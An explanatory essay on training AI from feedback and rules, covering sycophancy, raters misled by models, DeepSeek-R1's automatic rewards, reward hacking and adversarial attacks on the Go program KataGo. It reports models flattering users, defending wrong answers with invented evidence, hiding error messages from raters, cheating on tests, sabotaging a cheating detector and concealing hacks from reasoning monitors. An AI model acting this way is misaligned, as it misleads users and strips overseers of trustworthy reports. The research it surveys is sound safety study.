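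More comparisons have quickly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much the true score can improve. It grows roughly with:

√(the smaller of *K* and log *M*)

*M* is the number of comparisons, and *K* is the amount of drift that developers allow. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log *M*, so the possible improvement rises by only about 41%. The formula also implies that developers should set the penalty so that *K* grows with log *M*. Allowing less drift wastes some of the data, and allowing more risks over-optimisation.

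In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best improvement followed this pattern closely. It still did when the researchers added random noise that reversed 33.6% of the labels, though slightly less closely. This agrees with the MNIST result, where the errors were also random.

A more accurate reward model can be worse to train with. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) had language models judge pairs of short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and others chose immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the judges were used to train other models to write stories, the ones that chose immediately produced the better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one typical pair, the model trained by the reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and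 then dropped to 501, while the model trained by the other judge reached 961.

The two kinds of judge had learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. A smaller test with a different reference judge was inconclusive. The same general pattern appeared earlier in the chess machine Deep Thought, which continued to agree more with grandmasters after its play had stopped improving.

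Apart from the summaries study by Stiennon and colleagues, most of this evidence comes from simulations in which an AI model replaces the human raters and its judgements count as correct by definition. These simulations measure how far a reward model departs from its raters, but they can't detect cases where the raters are wrong. The summaries study couldn't either, because it used raters' preferences as the final test of quality.

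### Learned flattery

The best-studied mistake that raters share is preferring answers that agree with the user. This leads to sycophancy, in which a model flatters its users or adopts their views at the expense of accuracy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that Perez and colleagues found that larger language models more often repeated the answer a user seemed to prefer, and that Sharma and colleagues then found sycophancy in five AI assistants across many kinds of writing tasks. Sharma's team also examined existing comparisons by human raters and found that an answer was more likely to be preferred if it matched the user's views, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026).

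*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user half the time and otherwise corrects them, and raters choose the agreeable answer in 55% of comparisons. A reward model that fits their choices will score agreement 0.2 points higher than correction. With the drift penalty's weight, *β*, at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4, so the model now agrees 88% of the time. The penalty doesn't prevent this because the starting model already agreed often.

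OpenAI had a public failure of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

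The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the case doesn't prove how much the clicks contributed.

The checks before release had much the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but their trial couldn't show whether they liked it for a bad reason. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, however, and went with the positive numbers.

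### Is preference training really to blame?

Many researchers have assumed that human comparisons are the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it sided with a user's stated opinion, and how often it was too supportive when giving personal advice. Averaged over the three models, the scores were:

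| | After pretraining | After demonstrations | After comparisons | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Too supportive in advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before the models learned from comparisons. Training on comparisons raised it in only four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The big increase in over-supportive advice came from training on demonstrations. One model's tendency to side with users rose more during its last training stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, than during training on comparisons.

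These results weaken the claim that comparisons are the main cause of flattery, but they don't rule out human judgement as a cause. Somebody chose the demonstrations because they looked like good answers. Developers also often take demonstrations from existing models, which may have learned to flatter from earlier raters. All three models learned from comparisons by direct methods, not through reinforcement learning against a reward model or from millions of users' clicks, so the study provides little evidence of how strongly those can amplify flattery.

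Sycophancy is still common in 2026. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies and found that every one offered more considerations in favour of a person's initial leaning than against it. Newer models were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than older ones. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models on 390 conversations designed to elicit sycophancy. Failure rates ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and five of the eight models failed in roughly half the conversations or more.

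### Convincing answers and hidden failures

Flattery sways raters even when they could have judged an answer correctly, and on harder tasks they may be unable to tell whether an answer is right. Lang and Forré (2025) recount an early example in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and people judged it from video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, and the raters approved. The robot didn't need to understand cameras or people for this to happen, because training reinforced the movements that earned approval.

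*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in language models. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was correct. Some judged answers to questions about a long passage, and others judged computer programs. People judged the models' answers correct more often after RLHF, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose by about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and some of their faulty programs passed the simple tests people ran.

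With an hour and the right expertise, many of these people would presumably have found the mistakes. But developers need huge numbers of ratings, so real raters also work under time limits, and the tasks they judge become harder as models improve.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), by Leon Lang and colleagues, is a theoretical study of raters who see only part of what happened. Suppose an AI agent's software installations succeed 60% of the time, and the rater sees only the log. If the agent leaves error messages in the log, the rater approves 60% of its attempts. If it suppresses them, the log always looks clean, and a rater who takes a clean log to mean success might approve 95%. Training then favours suppressing the messages, even though the installations succeed no more often.

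An agent may also do the opposite and waste effort on making its success visible, for example by producing a long, detailed log when a quick installation would have served the user better. In both cases, training rewards what the rater believes happened. A rater who knew that the agent suppressed errors would trust a clean log less, so the problem lies in the difference between what the rater believes about the agent and how it actually behaves.

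### What choices cannot reveal

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that even a clever learning algorithm can't spot and correct for raters' mistakes from behaviour alone. They model a person as a set of wants and a "planner" that turns those wants into actions, mistakes included. An observer sees only the actions, and many combinations of wants and planners produce exactly the same ones.

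If a rater chooses answer A over answer B in 70% of comparisons, the usual formula for reward models scores A 0.85 points higher than B. The formula is based on the assumption that people tend to choose what they value more, with some random error. The opposite assumption, that the rater tends to choose what they value *less*, would put B 0.85 points higher and predict the same choices equally well. A third explanation is that the rater wants nothing and just has a habit of picking A 70% of the time.

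People dismiss the last two explanations at once because of what they already know about human beings. Armstrong and Mindermann found that an algorithm could not reject them for being too complicated. The absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, or simpler, because a true account has to describe both human wants and failings in detail.

Inferring preferences from choices requires an assumption about human error, and RLHF assumes that errors are random. A rater who picks a confident wrong answer may want the truth and have been fooled, or may just like confidence. RLHF treats any consistent tendency as a preference, so it treats a pattern of such choices as a preference for confidence, even if the raters were fooled. More comparisons of the same kind would not change this.

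This result is less of a problem in practice than it sounds, because developers don't have to start from behaviour alone. People also say what they want, admit mistakes and say when they feel cheated, and psychologists know a good deal about common errors. Developers can use all of this, but they have to decide how to interpret it, and they can't check that decision by collecting more rating data.

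### Modelling what raters believe

Lang and Forré suggest one way to add the missing assumption. If developers knew what a rater believed had happened, they could treat the rater's approval as a judgement of that belief's content rather than of what really happened.

In their mathematics, a situation has certain features that the rater cares about, and each feature has an unknown value. The rater's score is the sum of these values, each multiplied by how strongly the rater believes the feature to be present:

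rater's score = sum of (believed strength of feature × value of feature)

The true score uses the same values but multiplies them by how strongly each feature is really present. Take the robot hand, with grasping the ball and lifting it as the two features. A rater gives 10 points when they believe the hand grasped and lifted the ball, and 6 when they believe it only grasped the ball. Grasping is therefore worth 6 points and lifting is worth 4. Now the hand only moves in front of the ball, and the rater, fooled into believing it grasped the ball, gives it 6 points. Ordinary RLHF would reinforce this trick. The belief model attributes the 6 points to grasping, and since the hand didn't grasp the ball, the true score is 0.

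This works only if the rater's beliefs vary enough. If every video had led the rater to believe there was both a grasp and a lift, the 10 points could have been split between them in any way. Lang and Forré prove that the true scores can be recovered when the rater's beliefs about the available observations cover, in a precise mathematical sense, all the combinations of features that can occur.

The method also requires knowing what the rater believed and what really happened, and both are hard to find out. Lang and Forré show that an exact model of the rater isn't necessary, as long as the model is flexible enough to include the rater's real beliefs as one possibility. They propose building such a model from concepts that a large AI model has already learned, but this proposal is preliminary and includes no experiments. The work answers Armstrong and Mindermann's objection in principle,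 since it replaces the assumption of random error with a better one, but developers would still have to describe the rater correctly.

### Helping raters judge

A more practical approach is to help raters notice what they would otherwise miss. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries, and raters who read its criticisms found about 50% more flaws. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model, CriticGPT, to criticise computer code. People who reviewed code with its help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but a person working with it did this less than CriticGPT alone.

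Khan and colleagues (2024) had two AI models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge wasn't allowed to read. The models could quote from the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help.

These experiments show that AI help can correct errors that come from lack of time or information. They all used tasks where the researchers could independently establish the flaws or answers. It is much less clear how a critic would help with a question of values, or with a false claim that the critic would also judge to be true. If the critic and the model it criticises were trained on the same kind of ratings, they may well miss the same problems.

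Developers can also address sycophancy by changing the training itself. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* proposes a version of preference training that stops the model from becoming more likely to agree with users, while otherwise changing the result as little as possible. Yang and colleagues recommend starting earlier, by choosing and adjusting the text and demonstrations used in training. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to hold back models that behave badly, even if users seem to like them.

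When *FIGS* told eight models to put accuracy first, all eight became more likely to withhold justified support. In 110 conversations where the user deserved some support, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 5.5% to 41.8%. An instruction or reward that discourages agreement in general replaces one systematic error with another, because the user is sometimes right.

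## Are written rules and automatic checks more reliable than human feedback?

A program applies a written rule the same way every time and can't be swayed by flattery. That makes rules an attractive alternative to human raters, but their reliability depends on how they are used. MYCIN's rules directly produced its behaviour, while AlphaGo Zero learned its behaviour by playing games scored under the rules of Go. Developers also write rules in ordinary English and have a language model judge whether an answer follows them.

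### Rules that produce the behaviour

Expert systems could match human experts in a narrow subject. In a 1979 test, eight specialists rated treatment plans for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had written them. They found the plans from MYCIN, an expert system, acceptable 65% of the time, while the figures for five members of Stanford's medical faculty ranged from 42.5% to 62.5%.

Written rules caused trouble in cases their writers had not considered. John McCarthy gave the example of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN would have recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably have killed the bacteria, but the patient would have died long before then. MYCIN had no rule about replacing lost fluids and no way to detect that such a rule was missing.

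Rules also took a lot of work to maintain. From 1980 the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to check that customers' orders included the right cables, cabinets and circuit boards. By 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. But the company kept releasing new products, and a new part could affect the rules about old ones. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules, and its maintainers changed roughly half of them every year.

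Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to give programs the common sense that systems like MYCIN lacked. Over almost four decades, his team collected tens of millions of facts and rules, but Cyc never came close to an ordinary person's understanding of the world.

Learned systems fail on unfamiliar cases too, but with written rules a person can find the faulty one and correct it, as a programmer could have done for MYCIN by adding a rule about fluids. With ordinary software, programmers can sometimes even prove that a certain kind of failure can't happen.

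Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude write proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026).

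Google already tested these libraries by feeding them huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for crashes. This checks only the inputs tried. Even a 20-byte input has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values, too many for any computer to try, but a proof covers them all. While working on the proofs, Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

People don't have to trust Claude to accept the proofs, because a small separate program checks every step, and people can verify that program on its own. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that it doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense, since the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

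EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply only to 239 test programs, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Within those limits, they guarantee that a program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. A library that converted pounds to dollars at the wrong rate could still meet that standard. Kleppmann expects that, as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part will be specifying what the software should do. Nobody has a definition of good advice as exact as the one programmers can give for "does not crash".

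### Rules that score a learner

Claude can find a proof by any method, because the checker examines only the result. Similarly, in training with verifiable rewards, a model learns to produce answers and a hand-written program scores them. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used this method to train two reasoning models from the same pretrained model.

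DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without demonstrations, using only two kinds of reward. The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer was right or the code passed its tests. The format reward depended on whether the model put its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek added the two rewards with equal weight.

The model made 16 attempts at each question. The training algorithm subtracted the average reward from each attempt's reward, then divided the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the 16 rewards varied. Ignoring the format reward, if eight attempts are right, each right one counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1. If only one is right, it counts as +3.87 and each wrong one as −0.26. A rare success on a hard question therefore has almost four times as much influence as a success on a question that the model gets right half the time.

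R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Both results were well above the average for human competitors. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can check them very easily.

Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they observed that large-scale reinforcement learning tends to exploit mistakes in these models. Retraining the reward model to correct them would also have taken a lot of computing power and complicated the process.

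The two rules left out things that readers care about. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced accuracy. DeepSeek also used demonstrations and, near the end, learned reward models for helpfulness and safety. The table compares R1-Zero with successive stages of R1:

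| Model | Training just completed | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Accuracy and format rewards | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1, stage 1 | A few thousand demonstrations | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1, stage 2 | Automatic rewards | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1, stage 3 | Demonstrations of reasoning and other tasks | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, finished | Automatic rewards and learned reward models | 79.8% | 87.6% |

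In the training of R1-Zero and R1, each kind of reward mainly improved what it measured. Automatic rewards were enough to make R1-Zero very good at mathematics, but it did poorly on AlpacaEval, which measures how often an AI judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model. The last stage of R1's training raised its AlpacaEval score by 25 points and hardly changed its mathematics score.

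Some of the final gain may reflect what AI judges rate highly rather than what people find helpful, because the reward model for helpfulness was trained on the judgements of another AI model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek collected those judgements using the prompt format of ArenaHard, another test with an AI judge, on which R1's score also rose sharply in the last stage. DeepSeek used the learned rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 training steps, because it found that longer use could lead R1 to exploit them.

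Exact checks can also make small mistakes. If the answer key has "1/2", a crude checker may reject "0.5". *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of similar projects, concludes that simple accuracy rewards leave little room for exploitation but can fail in unusual cases. To handle such cases, ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, used language models to judge whether answers were correct. A language model can recognise that 0.5 equals ½, but using one as the checker means relying on a learned judge again, and the model being trained might exploit its mistakes.

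### Passing the check without doing the task

In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and steered the boat in circles to hit them repeatedly. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players did on average. The score was exact, but it wasn't a good measure of winning a race.

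Programming tasks offer many opportunities for reward hacking. Suppose a model has to write a function that sorts lists, and the checker tests it on three lists. A function that stores the three correct results and returns the matching one would get full marks without being able to sort anything. The developer could add more tests, but a program that can change the test files or stop the tests early may pass those as well.

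Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025 that learning to cheat on tests can make a model behave badly elsewhere. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew could be cheated. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it began to behave worse on tests of other behaviour. When the researchers asked it to help build a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, although nobody had rewarded it for sabotage. RLHF made it behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

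When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. One plausible explanation is that the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat are often dishonest in other ways, and that permission to cheat weakened this association. If so, a reward that carries almost no information about human values can still affect how a model acts on values it learned from human text. The researchers had deliberately made cheating easy to learn, so the study is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

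A later study, *Why do models task game*, found weak evidence of a similar connection across existing models. Models that cheated more often on agent tasks were also more likely to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. Both habits may have a common cause, such as a developer's priorities. When models misreported their work, their written reasoning often contained no plan to deceive, only something like a remark that it was time to summarise.

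Penalising cheating wherever it appears can make a model mention its cheating less often without making it cheat less. In a small training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

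If the signs of hacking in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run, Google kept the penalty from affecting the reasoning, and the model continued to mention its hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the model to mention a smaller share of its hacks. This made the reasoning less useful for catching cheating, and the cheating continued.

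### Written principles and a learned grader

For many tasks, a developer can describe a good answer but can't write a program that recognises one. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, published in 2024, are meant to bring some of the precision of rules to such tasks. They deal mainly with when and how a model should refuse a request. People break the desired behaviour into simple statements about an answer, such as "it contains a brief apology" or "it lectures the user". A language model acting as the grader estimates the probability that each statement is true. The score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, like Samuel's formula for checkers positions, and an algorithm fits the weights so that the better answers in a small set of examples score higher. OpenAI adds this score to the one from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness.

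Suppose an apology and a clear refusal each have a weight of 1, and lecturing has a weight of −2. For a short, polite refusal, the grader might give probabilities of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.05, for a weighted score of 1.83. A refusal that also scolds the user might get 0.90, 0.95 and 0.90, for a score of 0.05. But if the lecture sounds like friendly concern and the grader puts the probability of lecturing at 0.10, the score rises to 1.65. Training could then teach the model to lecture in a friendlier tone.

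OpenAI's method scored 97.1 on a measure that combined safety with not refusing harmless requests, while a model trained on human feedback scored 91.7. The method also makes the standard easier to inspect and change. If OpenAI decides that refusals shouldn't include an apology, it can change one statement's role and refit the weights, without asking people to rate thousands of new answers.

However, only the statements and the formula are explicit. The grader's understanding of "lectures the user" comes from its training, and nobody can read it the way a doctor could read one of MYCIN's rules. A single grader is also likely to make the same mistake on every similar answer. DeepSeek's safety reward for R1 was only partly explicit too. DeepSeek labelled answers to 106,000 prompts as safe or unsafe according to written guidelines, then trained a network to predict the labels and used its predictions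 as the reward.

### A Go program with an exact reward

Researchers can use Go to test what happens when the reward has none of these faults. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program when researchers began attacking it in 2022, learns from self-play, much as AlphaZero does. Its reward doesn't approximate the goal or depend on raters who could make mistakes.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program purely to beat KataGo. This attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read the network's weights. The first strategy it found was to get KataGo to pass too early. A Go game ends after two passes in a row, and the attacker played so that it would be ahead at that point under the scoring rules KataGo had trained with. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search.

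A hand-written rule stopped this. The researchers prohibited KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version. The rule worked because people could say exactly what the mistake was.

When the researchers retrained the attacker against the modified program, it found a weakness that was much harder to describe in a rule. The attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them. For most of the game, it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the attacker captures the whole ring.

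This strategy won 97.3% of games against the ordinary KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of games with 10 million simulations per move, which takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. More search reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the search relied on the same network to evaluate most positions.

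The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. A person can use its strategy without a computer. After studying the attacker's games, one of the researchers won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Wang and colleagues describe the researcher as a Go expert, but *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes the strategy as simple enough for an amateur to copy.

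### Wrong signal or poor generalisation

The boat and KataGo both behaved in ways their developers didn't want, but for different reasons. The boat earned a high score by going round in circles, so its training signal was wrong. KataGo's signal was right, because KataGo got a loss when it lost a ring of stones, but what the network learned from that signal did not apply to unfamiliar positions. Checking how the training signal would have scored the bad behaviour shows which kind of failure occurred.

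The two problems need different remedies. More training with the same reward would have made the boat even better at circling. KataGo needed more experience of rings, and could then learn to handle them with its existing reward.

Language models can fail because the training signal is wrong or because they generalise badly from a signal that is right. When GPT-4o flattered its users, many of them clicked thumbs-up, so at least part of the signal was wrong. Suppose instead that a model refuses to explain how to make a poison but gives the recipe when someone asks for it as a poem. Raters would have marked that answer down if they had seen it, so the model has generalised badly. More careful raters would help with the flattery but might not prevent the poem from working. The first kind of failure can also lead to the second. In Anthropic's study of cheating, the tests rewarded cheating, and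 the model generalised from that to sabotage, which no test had rewarded.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

Rings seem to have been too rare in KataGo's training for the network to gain much from learning a general method for judging them. A contributor to the online discussion *Go has been un-solved* estimated that they had appeared in far fewer than a few tenths of a percent of self-play games.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers therefore started 0.08% of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that already contained rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But when researchers trained the attacker further against the repaired program, it learned a variation that worked.

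Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and tried two others. For one, they ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo then trained against it. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a different type of network, a vision transformer. Some people had suspected that KataGo's usual type, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, was bad at judging large rings. The table gives the win rates of attackers trained against each version:

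| Go program | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different attackers and amounts of search, so they don't rank the repairs exactly. More search usually helped the defending program. According to *Beyond the Board*, the attacker that beat the December 2023 version in 65% of games won 27% when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations. One new attacker beat the program from the nine rounds in 81% of games at 512 simulations per move, but in 4% at 4,096.

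The repairs made attacks harder without making the program safe, and the result for the vision transformer suggests that the type of network wasn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues think the cause may be self-play. A program that only meets an opponent with the same blind spot gains little from exploring positions in which the blind spot matters. The researchers also found a new attack with no ring, in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations per move.

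People find the different ring attacks about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo's network did not transfer what it had learned from one to the next. KataGo's developer pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that features such as the size of the ring can combine in an enormous number of ways. An attacker needs to find only one combination that works.

Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might make a Go program fully secure. KataGo needed fairly little computing to learn to resist any particular attack, but in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. The rules of Go provided a correct label for every game without extra work, whereas developers who look for a language model's blind spots also have to find a reliable way to judge the answers they uncover.
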